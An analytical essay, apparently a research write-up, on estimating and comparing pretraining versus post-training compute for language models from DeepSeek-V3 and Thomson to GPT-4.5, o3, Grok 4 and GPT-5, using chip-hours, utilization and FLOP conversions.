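Post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization) used 1.7% as many chip-hours as pretraining and 0.65% as many FLOP. Counting the two middle stages as post-training would raise these figures to 7.7% and 3.2%.

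The model has 3 billion active parameters and its developers trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens, so the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 4.5e22 FLOP. That is about a fifth below the hardware-based total of 5.7e22 FLOP, which is close agreement for two independent methods.

### Models that start from someone else's base

Several reports from 2026 describe models with much larger ratios. Most of the developers started with an open model and continued its pretraining on their own text, and their tables count only their own compute. The denominator therefore omits the original developer's pretraining, which is usually the largest stage.

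Thomson-1.0-Large, a model for legal, tax and other professional work, shows how much this matters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and calculated compute with the European Commission's version of the hardware method. Their figures group as follows:

| Stage | B200-hours | Assumed utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,337 | 85% | 2.50e23 |
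| Preference optimization | 1,002 | 66% | 5.4e21 |
| First RL stage, with judges | 15,360 | 35% | 4.3e22 |
| Second RL stage, with judges | 35,144 | 56% | 1.60e23 |

The three later stages together used 142% as many chip-hours as continued pretraining and 84% as many FLOP. For the smaller version, Thomson-1.0-Small, the ratios are 191% and 96%.

The judge models ran on 32 dedicated chips throughout both RL stages and used about 12% of post-training FLOP. Grading therefore takes a noticeable share of compute when the task is to write a legal research report, which no simple rule can check.

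Including the Qwen base's pretraining would sharply lower Thomson's post-training ratio. Ciarfaglia and colleagues put the training data for the previous generation, Qwen3, at 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.5 used the same amount, its 17 billion active parameters imply about 3.7e24 FLOP of pretraining, and the ratio falls from 84% to about 5%. This estimate still excludes Alibaba's own post-training of the model, which could already follow instructions and reason when Chen and colleagues received it.

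The same problem affects *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which covers two Cantonese models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The main RL stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, more than five times the 327 used for all the developers' other training (continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization). Including failed attempts would raise the RL figure to 2,472 hours, but a final-run count excludes them. The ratio reflects a small budget for continued pretraining at least as much as a large one for RL.

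Supervised fine-tuning can also account for most post-training compute. For a model focused on Indian languages, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 35,250 H200-hours of continued pretraining, 17,205 of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of RL. Post-training used 51% as much compute as continued pretraining, with RL contributing only 2 percentage points. The small amount of compute DeepSeek-R1 used for fine-tuning is therefore not a safe guide to every model.

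### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, is the source of the highest ratios of post-training to pretraining compute that appear to count a base model's full pretraining. In February 2026 it released the coding model Composer 1.5. According to the marketing agency Digital Applied, Cursor built it on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, scaled up RL twentyfold, and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model.

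That would put the ratio above 100%, but the claim is secondhand and comes without numbers. Cursor's forum announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, doesn't include the claim and refers readers to a separate blog post for the training approach. The ratio also depends on the unit. If the comparison were in chip-hours, with 35% utilization in pretraining and 10% in RL, a ratio of 100% would be only 29% in FLOP.

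Cursor says that 85% of the compute for a later model, Composer 2.5, went into "additional training and RL". The model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the other 15% is Kimi K2.5's original training, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did.

But the additional training includes more pretraining, so this isn't a post-training ratio. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes both continued pretraining and RL but doesn't give the compute used for each. If continued pretraining is counted with the base model's pretraining, post-training exceeds pretraining only if it makes up more than 50 of the 85 percentage points, which Cursor's figure allows but doesn't establish.

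### The ratios by date

The table below puts the disclosures together. "Continued only" marks ratios that leave out the base model's original pretraining.

| Released | Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Ratio | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% | H800-hours | Reported |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2,664,000 | 147,000 with R1-Zero | 5.5% | H800-hours | Reported |
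| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 4e25 | 1.5e23, RL only | 0.4% | FLOP | Derived by Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | – | 4e19, RL only | Under 0.01% | FLOP | Derived by Epoch AI |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 | – | – | Over 100% | Not stated | Secondhand |
| 2026 | EngGPT2 | 5.5e22 | 3.6e20 | 0.65% | FLOP | Reported |
| 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 15% of total, plus an unknown part of the rest | Up to 85% of total | Up to 567% | Not stated | Derived from a reported share |
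| 2026 | Thomson-1.0-Large | 2.50e23, continued only | 2.09e23 | 84% | FLOP | Derived from reported stages |
| Sep 2026 | CantoneseLLM v2 | Under 327, continued only | Over 1,697 | Over 500% | GPU-hours | Derived from reported stages |
| Oct 2026 | Indic-first model | 35,250, continued only | 17,968 | 51% | H200-hours | Derived from reported stages |

Even among the models with full pretraining in the denominator, the ratios run from under 0.01% to more than 100%, so no single correction factor could convert a pretraining-only count into a whole-pipeline count for all of them. A later release date doesn't always mean a higher ratio, since EngGPT2 came out about a year after R1 and has a lower one.

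The highest ratio has risen from 0.2% for V3 to 5.5% for R1 and then to more than 100% for Composer 1.5. The last and largest increase depends entirely on Cursor's models. Without them, R1 still has the highest ratio measured against a base model's full pretraining.

### Converting between chip-hours, FLOP and dollars

Reported utilization varies widely between developers, partly because they measure it differently. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining achieved 23% of the 8-bit peak that Epoch AI assumed for the H800, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek trained in mixed precision, so either figure is defensible, and the comparison with EngGPT2's 21% depends on which one is used.

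Thomson's 85% utilization in continued pretraining is far above the 30–40% that Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning training gives as typical of large runs. Chen and colleagues measured utilization while training the small model and applied the results to the large one. They describe a cross-check with the 6 × rule but don't report its result, so readers can't tell whether the 85% is right. If utilization in continued pretraining were 40% and the other stages were unchanged, Thomson's post-training ratio in FLOP would be 177% instead of 84%.

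Their RL figures are also uncertain. The first RL stage ran at 35% (±16.5 percentage points) and the second at 56% (±19). Chen and colleagues attribute the lower figure to short, varied tasks and to rewards arriving at different times. Tasks in the second stage were longer and more uniform, which kept the chips busier.

The timing data in *CantoneseLLM v2* show that generation took 81% of a typical step in the main RL stage for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. In an earlier RL stage that used much less compute, generation took only 37% and 23% of the time, respectively. Utilization can therefore differ greatly between RL stages, even for the same model.

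Utilization can also be low in stages other than RL. EngGPT2's midtraining ran at 8% utilization, which Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute to the way their software processed and masked the data. Their post-training FLOP and chip-hours also imply an average of 8%.

Converting the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute from chip-hours to FLOP requires only the relative chip utilization of the two stages. In EngGPT2, utilization was 2.6 times as high in pretraining as in post-training. In Thomson-1.0-Large, the two differed by a factor of 1.7. These are the only models in the table whose developers published utilization for both stages, and EngGPT2's post-training was mostly not RL.

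Denain and Wu had to assume how much utilization differs between pretraining and RL when they converted Epoch AI's FLOP estimates into dollars. They converted FLOP into chip time and multiplied by an hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00. They assumed 15–35% utilization for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, they assumed 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

The two RL ranges lead to quite different costs. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are about 23% for pretraining, 10% for RL in the main text and 3% for RL in the appendix. A FLOP of RL would then cost 2.3 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining using the main text's range, and 7.2 times as much using the appendix's. The invented model from the first section uses 20% as many FLOP for RL as for pretraining. In dollars, its RL would cost 46% as much as its pretraining with the main text's range and 145% as much with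 the appendix's, so the choice of range determines whether RL appears to cost less than pretraining or more.

The gaps for EngGPT2 and Thomson are closer to the gap in the main text, but they support it only weakly because neither model went through RL on the scale that a leading company uses.

The same figures, applied in reverse, convert R1's 5.5% in chip-hours to about 2.4% or 0.8% in FLOP, both far below the original estimate of 20%. The ratio is still 5.5% in dollars because DeepSeek priced every H800-hour at $2. The dollar and chip-hour ratios differ only when a developer uses different chips, or pays different prices, for the two stages.

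### Ratios at the largest companies

The developers in the table are not a random sample, because some had a reason to publish low figures. Chen and colleagues argue that organizations with modest budgets can build competitive models, and put the cost of the final run for Thomson-1.0-Large at under $450,000. Ciarfaglia and colleagues likewise present EngGPT2 as an efficient model. A company that spent heavily on RL and regarded its methods as a trade secret would have less reason to publish a breakdown.

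In its analysis of reasoning training, Epoch AI put the largest training runs above 1e26 FLOP, more than 200 times Thomson's total and more than 1,700 times EngGPT2's. A developer that starts from a free base model can reach a high ratio of post-training compute to base-model compute with little RL. To reach 100% on a base model that took 1e26 FLOP, a developer would need another 1e26 FLOP of post-training and enough suitable tasks to train on.

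Learning from a stronger model biases the ratios in the other direction. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on text from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini. V3 also learned from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours that DeepSeek lists for V3's post-training almost certainly exclude that model's own training, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000. When the student's count leaves out the teacher's RL, a low ratio shows that imitation takes little compute, but it is weak evidence of how much RL a company at the frontier needs to develop the ability in the first place.

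Developers can also move the same kind of material into an earlier stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says V3's base model had already seen a significant amount of reasoning during pretraining, which helped it produce solutions that RL could then reinforce. For the small models in *It's All Training* (2026), developers wrote instructions and reasoning into a synthetic pretraining corpus and used no separate fine-tuning or RL, so the post-training ratio is zero. Neither of the two counts includes the compute used to produce the corpus, which included running a 12-billion-parameter model over every source text.

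The most direct evidence about the large companies in this period is a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Epoch AI quotes. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. This fits the low ratios of V3 and R1. But he also wrote that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Even $100 million would be about 340 times what DeepSeek reported for R1.

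## How the compute of GPT-4.5, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 is estimated

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 in 2025, and xAI released Grok 4. Neither company has published the training compute of these models, in total or by stage. The available figures are outside estimates, mostly by Epoch AI, which combine a few public clues with assumptions. Some clues concern pretraining and others concern RL, so each model's compute has to be estimated differently.

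### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so its pretraining-only and whole-pipeline compute should be almost the same. According to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training until reasoning models arrived around September 2024. Epoch illustrates this for GPT-4.5 with $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Nearly all the uncertainty in GPT-4.5's total compute is therefore about pretraining.

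Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision. The list groups GPT-4.5 with models whose compute Epoch AI guessed from their benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI later put the model at more than 1e26 FLOP, which fits the evidence about hardware better.

That evidence comes from an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, in which Epoch AI estimated what the GPT-4.5 run cost:

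| Input | Low estimate (10th percentile) | High estimate (90th percentile) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | Typical cloud prices of about $2 |

Epoch AI multiplied these inputs to estimate a cost in dollars and did not estimate FLOP, because it had better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the amount of computation. Estimating FLOP also requires the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second and a utilization, assumed here to be 35%. The low inputs give 86 million chip-hours and 1.1e26 FLOP, and the high inputs give 396 million chip-hours and 4.9e26 FLOP.

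This range is a little too wide, since a small cluster doesn't necessarily mean a short run. If cluster size and run length vary independently, the middle 80% of outcomes is about 1.3e26 to 4.0e26 FLOP, with a midpoint of 2.3e26. For 6.4e25 to be right, the chips must have averaged 10% utilization at the midpoint, or 21% with the smallest cluster and the shortest run. Denain and Wu's utilization range for pretraining starts at 15%, so 6.4e25 is possible, but only if every input is near the bottom of its range.

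The 35% utilization is harder to check. According to leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 would then imply a utilization of about 33%. But Epoch AI calculated that estimate from hardware and training time, so it must have assumed a utilization there too.

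OpenAI's power capacity provides a separate check on the size of the cluster. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 40,000 chips need 58 megawatts and 100,000 need 145. Either cluster would have fitted into OpenAI's fleet, but one at the top of the range would have used almost three-quarters of the company's capacity at the start of 2024, or a quarter at the end, which is a very large share for one run.

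At the midpoint of every input, the run cost about $390 million. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 is less consistent. The $200 million in its illustration would buy about 1.2e26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization. In a footnote to the same sentence, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million. That would buy up to about 3e26 FLOP. Both amounts are above 1e26 FLOP, too high to fit the 6.4e25 on the list.

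### OpenAI's 2024 budget

The cost estimate was part of a larger attempt to find out where OpenAI's compute went. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as one installment of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, for a total research cost of $2 billion. It added this to the training cost, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two, and got $5 billion for research and development. The reports rest on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

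Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Denain and Wu put the total at about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. GPT-4.5, at $390 million, would account for around four-fifths of that total.

The budget is weak evidence for the GPT-4.5 estimate, because the $480 million already includes that estimate. The $5 billion is independent of the estimate but too large to rule out much. At $2 per chip-hour, it would pay for 2.5 billion chip-hours, more than six times the high estimate for GPT-4.5.

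For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars. It used wide ranges, since it wanted a total for the company and not a figure for each model:

| Model | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1e25 FLOP | 5e25 FLOP |
| GPT-4o mini | 1e24 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP |
| Reasoning models (o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the December preview of o3) | 1% of the base model's compute | 30% of the base model's compute |
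| Updates of GPT-4o and other models | 1% of GPT-4o's compute | 100% of GPT-4o's compute |

The third row is the nearest thing to a published estimate of RL compute for o1 and o3.

### o1 and o3

Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its larger o-series models on GPT-4o and the smaller ones on GPT-4o mini. An estimate for o3 therefore adds the compute used for RL to GPT-4o's compute.

Both parts are uncertain. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4o at 3.8e25 FLOP, again apparently from benchmark scores, which is within the range in the spending analysis. A model's size can also be estimated from its price and speed, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run and usually produces text more slowly. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* describes how Epoch AI used both to approximate the size of GPT-4o, and extends the method to o1 and o3 with speed measurements from the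 testing firm Artificial Analysis. But the 6 × parameters × tokens rule also requires the number of tokens, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed either.

The main evidence for the RL stage is a chart that OpenAI showed in the livestream announcing o3's release. It plots scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, against training compute. The chart shows the final version of o3 at 10 times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis included.

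If the axis meant total compute, o3 would have used ten times as much as o1. Assuming o1's base model took 3.8e25 FLOP, o3 would have taken at least 3.8e26, near the top of the range for GPT-4.5. If the axis meant RL compute alone, the two models could share a base model and differ only in the RL stage, which is comparatively small.

The second reading is almost certainly right. Epoch AI points to the earliest version of o1 on the chart, which has four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 and still solves about 25% of the AIME problems. A model with so little total training compute would probably do very badly on them. If o3's total were 4e25 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of it would be 4e21, half of what ImageGPT used. The chart also shows many versions of o1 with different amounts of compute. Under the first reading, OpenAI would have stopped pretraining at many different points and applied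 reasoning training to each unfinished model, which would make little sense.

Scores for ordinary models support this. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) lists a score of 9.3% for GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME. The weakest o1 on OpenAI's chart scored much higher, so it must have benefited from a full pretraining run that the axis leaves out.

Estimating o3's RL compute from the ratio of 10 also requires an estimate for o1, because OpenAI has not disclosed o1's RL compute. If o1 used the 6e23 FLOP that Epoch AI first estimated for DeepSeek-R1's main RL phase, o3 used 6e24, or 16% of GPT-4o's 3.8e25. DeepSeek's published chip-hours imply about 1.2e23 FLOP at the same utilization, which would put o3 at 1.2e24, or 3%. Both R1 figures may be too low for o1. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably the larger model because it costs much more to run, and a larger model uses more compute per rollout token.

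The assumed range of 1% to 30% is consistent with both results. If o1 and the released o3 had the same base model and both fall within this range, a tenfold gap between them narrows it to 1–3% for o1 and 10–30% for o3, or about 4e24 to 1.1e25 FLOP of RL for o3. This estimate is rough because the spending analysis covers the December 2024 preview of o3, while the chart shows the version OpenAI released four months after o1.

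A footnote in Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 also implies an upper limit on o3's training compute. It lists o3 among the leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than about 6.3e25 FLOP. If the base model, GPT-4o, took 3.8e25 FLOP, that would leave up to 2.5e25 FLOP for RL, or 66% of the base model's compute.

None of this was enough for a point estimate, so Epoch AI marks o1 and o3 as speculative on its list and leaves their compute blank. It can't infer the figure from test scores as it does for GPT-4o, because reasoning models also score higher by using more compute while they answer. Epoch AI includes the two models only because they were probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had the hardware for training on that scale. The listing is therefore a judgment about the base model and doesn't include an estimate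 of RL compute.

OpenAI has not said whether the factor of 10 refers to FLOP or chip-hours. This matters less for o3 than for Grok 4, because OpenAI compared two RL runs, which probably had similar utilization.

### Grok 3

Estimates for Grok 4 build on Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, based on training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk, and labels the figure high-precision. The public statements support a wider range.

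Most estimates of Grok 3's training compute are multiples of Grok 2's, which Epoch AI puts at 3.0e25 FLOP. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk as saying that Grok 3's pretraining took 10 times as much compute as Grok 2's, on 100,000 H100 chips, which gives 3.0e26 FLOP. At the launch, xAI's researchers said 10 to 15 times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), which gives 3.0e26 to 4.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 is just above the top of that range.

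It is also unclear what the multiple compares. R&D World reports the same multiples, 10 and 15, for the power of xAI's Colossus cluster relative to its previous one. A cluster can be 15 times as powerful without the training run being 15 times as large. xAI says in its announcement that Grok 3 had 10 times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models", but doesn't name them.

Estimates based on chip-hours are lower. R&D World puts Grok 3's training at around 200 million GPU-hours, which 100,000 chips would supply in 83 days. At the 30–50% utilization that Epoch AI considers typical, this comes to between 2.1e26 and 3.6e26 FLOP. Reaching 4.6e26 FLOP in the same number of GPU-hours would require 65% of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput. Commentators who assume about three months on 100,000 chips at 40% utilization get roughly 3e26 FLOP, in line with Musk's factor of 10.

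It's also unclear how much RL any of these figures include. Musk's statement was about pretraining. xAI announced reasoning versions of Grok 3 on the same day and described their RL as unprecedented in scale, but said the models were still in training. A total based on the launch statements may therefore leave out some of their RL.

### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. The opening slide of the livestream showed Grok 4 with the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3, followed by an RL stage of about the same size. The written announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), likewise describes RL "at pretraining scale" on the company's 200,000 GPUs. That would be a post-training ratio of 100%, but xAI didn't give the unit.

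If xAI meant FLOP, Grok 4's 3e26 FLOP of pretraining implies another 3e26 FLOP of RL. Some commentators think xAI meant chip time, which yields fewer FLOP in RL because utilization is lower. They estimate Grok 4's RL compute to be between 6e25 and 9e25 FLOP.

The lower figure comes from xAI's prices for Grok 4, which are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading a prompt uses a chip much as pretraining does, while writing an answer resembles generating a rollout in RL. If prices are proportional to chip time, a chip does a fifth as much arithmetic per hour when it writes as when it reads, and a fifth of 3e26 is 6e25. The higher figure assumes that RL runs at a third to a quarter of pretraining's utilization.

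The gap is probably smaller than the price argument implies. Companies also set prices by what customers will pay, and RL includes parameter updates as well as generation. Suppose pretraining and parameter updates run at 40% utilization and generation at 8%. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation takes a quarter of RL's FLOP, and RL's average utilization is 20%. RL would then perform half as many FLOP per chip-hour as pretraining, rather than a fifth as many. The commentators' figures fit better if xAI discarded most of its rollouts, as can happen when a model learns long tasks.

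| What "equal" means | RL | Total with 3e26 of pretraining | Post-training ratio in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal FLOP | 3e26 | 6e26 | 100% |
| Equal chip time, training once on every token | 1.5e26 | 4.5e26 | 50% |
| Equal chip time, commentators' higher figure | 9e25 | 3.9e26 | 30% |
| Equal chip time, commentators' lower figure | 6e25 | 3.6e26 | 20% |

The time between Grok 3 and Grok 4 suggests, though not decisively, that RL matched pretraining in chip time rather than in FLOP. xAI announced Grok 4 140 days after its post on Grok 3. In that time, 200,000 chips could supply at most 672 million chip-hours. Matching pretraining in chip time would take about 200 million chip-hours, or 42 days on the whole cluster. Matching its 3e26 FLOP would take 843 million chip-hours at 10% utilization, more than the cluster could supply, or 421 million at 20%. Equal FLOP was therefore feasible only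 if xAI ran RL at above 12.5% utilization and gave it most of the cluster. xAI reports that it made its training six times as compute-efficient, but doesn't say whether the gain came from higher chip utilization or from learning more per FLOP.

Other launch claims are even less precise. R&D World quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", after one tenfold increase for Grok 3 and another for Grok 4. If this referred to total compute, Grok 4 would have used 3e27 FLOP. At 35% utilization, that would take 2.4 billion chip-hours, or 3.6 times what the cluster could supply between the two announcements. The second tenfold increase makes sense only for RL, which matches The Information's report that xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, Grok 3's RL compute was about 10%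 of its pretraining compute, measured in the same unit.

Epoch AI's own estimate of Grok 4's total training compute is about 5e26 FLOP. If Grok 4 shared Grok 3's pretraining, that total is hard to reconcile with equal FLOP for pretraining and RL, because two stages of 4.6e26 would add up to 9.2e26. Subtracting Grok 3's 4.6e26 from 5e26 leaves only 4e25 for RL, although the total is too heavily rounded for that difference to be reliable.

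The total of 5e26 FLOP also fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate of chip time. To work out the run's cost and environmental footprint, Epoch AI estimated that it took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew of Grok 3 and an assumed scale-up. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would produce 8.8e26 FLOP, so the total implies a utilization of 57%. This is above the usual 30–50%, and a run with a large RL stage should be below that range. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference in its account of the estimate, but it warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that both the FLOP and the GPU-hours are quite uncertain.

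Lower precision could explain the mismatch. Against the H100's 8-bit peak of 1.979e15 FLOP per second, the utilization would be an ordinary 29%, but xAI has not said that it trained Grok 4 in 8-bit precision. The mismatch could also come from Grok 3, whose 4.6e26 FLOP and reported 200 million GPU-hours imply an even higher utilization. If Epoch AI scaled up both a FLOP figure based on Musk's multiples and an hour count based on the cluster, the two would disagree for Grok 4 as well. At 30–50% of the 16-bit peak, 246 million GPU-hours gives 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. That range covers all the chip-time readings of the slide except the one that assumes training on every token, which is just above it.

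Epoch AI estimated the cost at $490 million in two ways, from rental prices and from chip depreciation plus electricity. The rental estimate and the electricity bill are both calculated from the 246 million hours, so the agreement between the two cost estimates is little evidence that the hours are right.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. There is no known cluster for it and no chart of its RL compute, so Epoch AI built up an estimate from the size of the model, in a thread on social media:

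| Step | Epoch AI's estimate | In FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | About 100 billion | – |
| Pretraining tokens | At least 30 trillion | – |
| Pretraining | – | Median of 3e25 |
| RL | 10–200% of pretraining | 3e24 to 6e25, at the median for pretraining |
| Total | – | Median of 5e25 |

The 6 × rule gives 1.8e25 FLOP for 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The median estimate is higher because 30 trillion tokens is a minimum. Pretraining would take 3e25 FLOP with 50 trillion tokens at the same model size, or with a somewhat larger model and fewer tokens. OpenAI has confirmed neither the parameter count nor the token count, and an error in either changes the compute estimate by the same factor. With 250 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, pretraining alone would take 7.5e25 FLOP.

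The widest range in the estimate is for RL compute, at 10–200% of pretraining compute. With pretraining fixed at 3e25, the total ranges from 3.3e25 to 9e25. The published median of 5e25 implies that RL used about two-thirds as much compute as pretraining. The midpoint of the RL range on a logarithmic scale is 45%, which would give a total of 4.3e25. The published median is slightly higher than the result of this simplest calculation, but the difference is well within the estimate's error.

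A range that reaches 200% is reasonable given how fast RL compute was growing. OpenAI increased it tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, and released GPT-5 about four months after o3. If o3's RL compute was 10–30% of its base model's, another tenfold increase on a base of the same size would bring the ratio to 100–300%. But Epoch AI doubts that OpenAI could scale RL this freely. It argues that the company lacked the time, experiments and training tasks to do much more RL than it did, and faced pressure from competitors such as Anthropic, whose models were better at coding.

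Epoch AI cites the same constraints to explain why OpenAI used a smaller base model for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. It estimates, on limited data, that reasoning training lets a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. Applying RL to a model of GPT-4.5's size would also have been slower and more expensive. This argument about incentives makes a smaller GPT-5 plausible, but it is not a measurement of its size.

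The GPT-5 estimate does support the comparison Epoch AI is most confident about, that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Even its high end, 9e25 FLOP, is below the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5, though it is above the 6.4e25 FLOP on the older list. The comparison covers only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 to develop once experiments are included, because reports projected that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

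### Flagship models from 2026

In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It has not published a figure that would test this. By November 2026 it had tried GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on its own office work, but its *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December, has no compute estimate for either. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November, gives a growth rate for frontier language models and no totals for individual ones.

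A general summary on Epoch AI's site still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but parts of that summary are out of date. Its figure for the largest AI data center, about 700,000 H100-equivalents, is less than half the 1.5 million on the November dashboard.

The "largest known" training run is the largest one that outsiders have enough evidence to estimate, and larger runs have very likely happened. The 1.5 million figure is for Colossus 2, the successor to the cluster that trained Grok 4. At 35% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform about 4e27 FLOP in 90 days, eight times Epoch AI's total for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 20 runs at Grok 4's price, though much of it went to serving customers.

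### How much weight each kind of clue can bear

The best evidence would be a developer's own parameter counts, token counts and chip-hours for each stage, which none of these four models has. What remains varies a great deal in quality. From most to least reliable:

| Clue | Used for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and training dates | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Grok 4 | Utilization is assumed |
| A stated multiple of an earlier model, for a known stage | Grok 3's pretraining, o3's RL | The earlier model's compute is itself uncertain or unknown |
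| Benchmark scores | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Unusable for reasoning models |
| Price and speed | GPT-4o, o1, o3 | They suggest a size but not a number of tokens |
| An RL share chosen by analogy | o-series, GPT-5 | The ranges span a factor of 20 to 30 |
| Launch claims without a unit or a stage | Grok 4 | They fit several totals |

Estimates start with hardware because outsiders can check it. Data centers are visible in satellite images and their chips have a known peak speed, so the compute estimate is probably within a factor of two or so. But this method mostly measures chip time, and it gives little information about how a developer divided that time between pretraining and RL.

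Multiples stated by a developer can be more precise than any outside estimate, since the developer knows both numbers. The tenfold multiple in OpenAI's chart is probably accurate, but it can't be converted to FLOP without knowing o1's RL compute. Benchmark scores are a better basis for estimates than price or speed because Epoch AI has tested them against models with known compute. Score-based estimates should still be treated with caution, since the one for GPT-4.5 was less than half the midpoint of the hardware-based estimate.

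A poor estimate of the RL share matters more when the share is large. For the o-series, raising the assumed share from 1% to 30% increases the whole-pipeline count by 29%, which is less than the uncertainty in GPT-4o's compute. For GPT-5, raising it from 10% to 200% multiplies the count by 2.7.

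## How the ranking of models changes with the count

Epoch AI publishes at most one training compute figure per model, which allows only one ranking. Splitting the estimates for GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 by stage allows two, one by pretraining compute and one by whole-pipeline compute. The figures in the table are new calculations from the inputs described in the previous section, not published estimates. Each cell gives a central value in FLOP, followed by a range.

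| Model | Pretraining only | Whole pipeline | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.3e26 (6.4e25–4.0e26) | 2.3e26 (6.5e25–4.0e26) | Low end from benchmark scores, the rest from chips and dates; post-training at 1% of pretraining |
| o3 | 3.8e25 (1e25–5e25) | 4.5e25 (1.0e25–6.5e25) | GPT-4o as the base model; RL at 1–30%, with 17% as the central value |
| GPT-5 | 3e25 (1.8e25–7.5e25) | 5e25 (2.0e25–2.3e26) | From 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens to 250 billion and 50 trillion; RL at 10–200%, with 67% as the central value |
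| Grok 3 | 3.0e26 (2.1e26–4.6e26) | 3.1e26 (2.1e26–5.1e26) | Musk's multiple of Grok 2, with GPU-hours for the low end and Epoch AI's total for the high end; RL at a tenth of Grok 4's |
| Grok 4 | 3.0e26 (2.1e26–4.6e26) | 3.9e26 (2.5e26–9.2e26) | The same pretraining as Grok 3; RL at 20–100%, with 30% as the central value |

The low end of each whole-pipeline range combines the lowest pretraining figure with the lowest post-training ratio, and the high end combines the highest of each, so the true values are unlikely to be near the ends.

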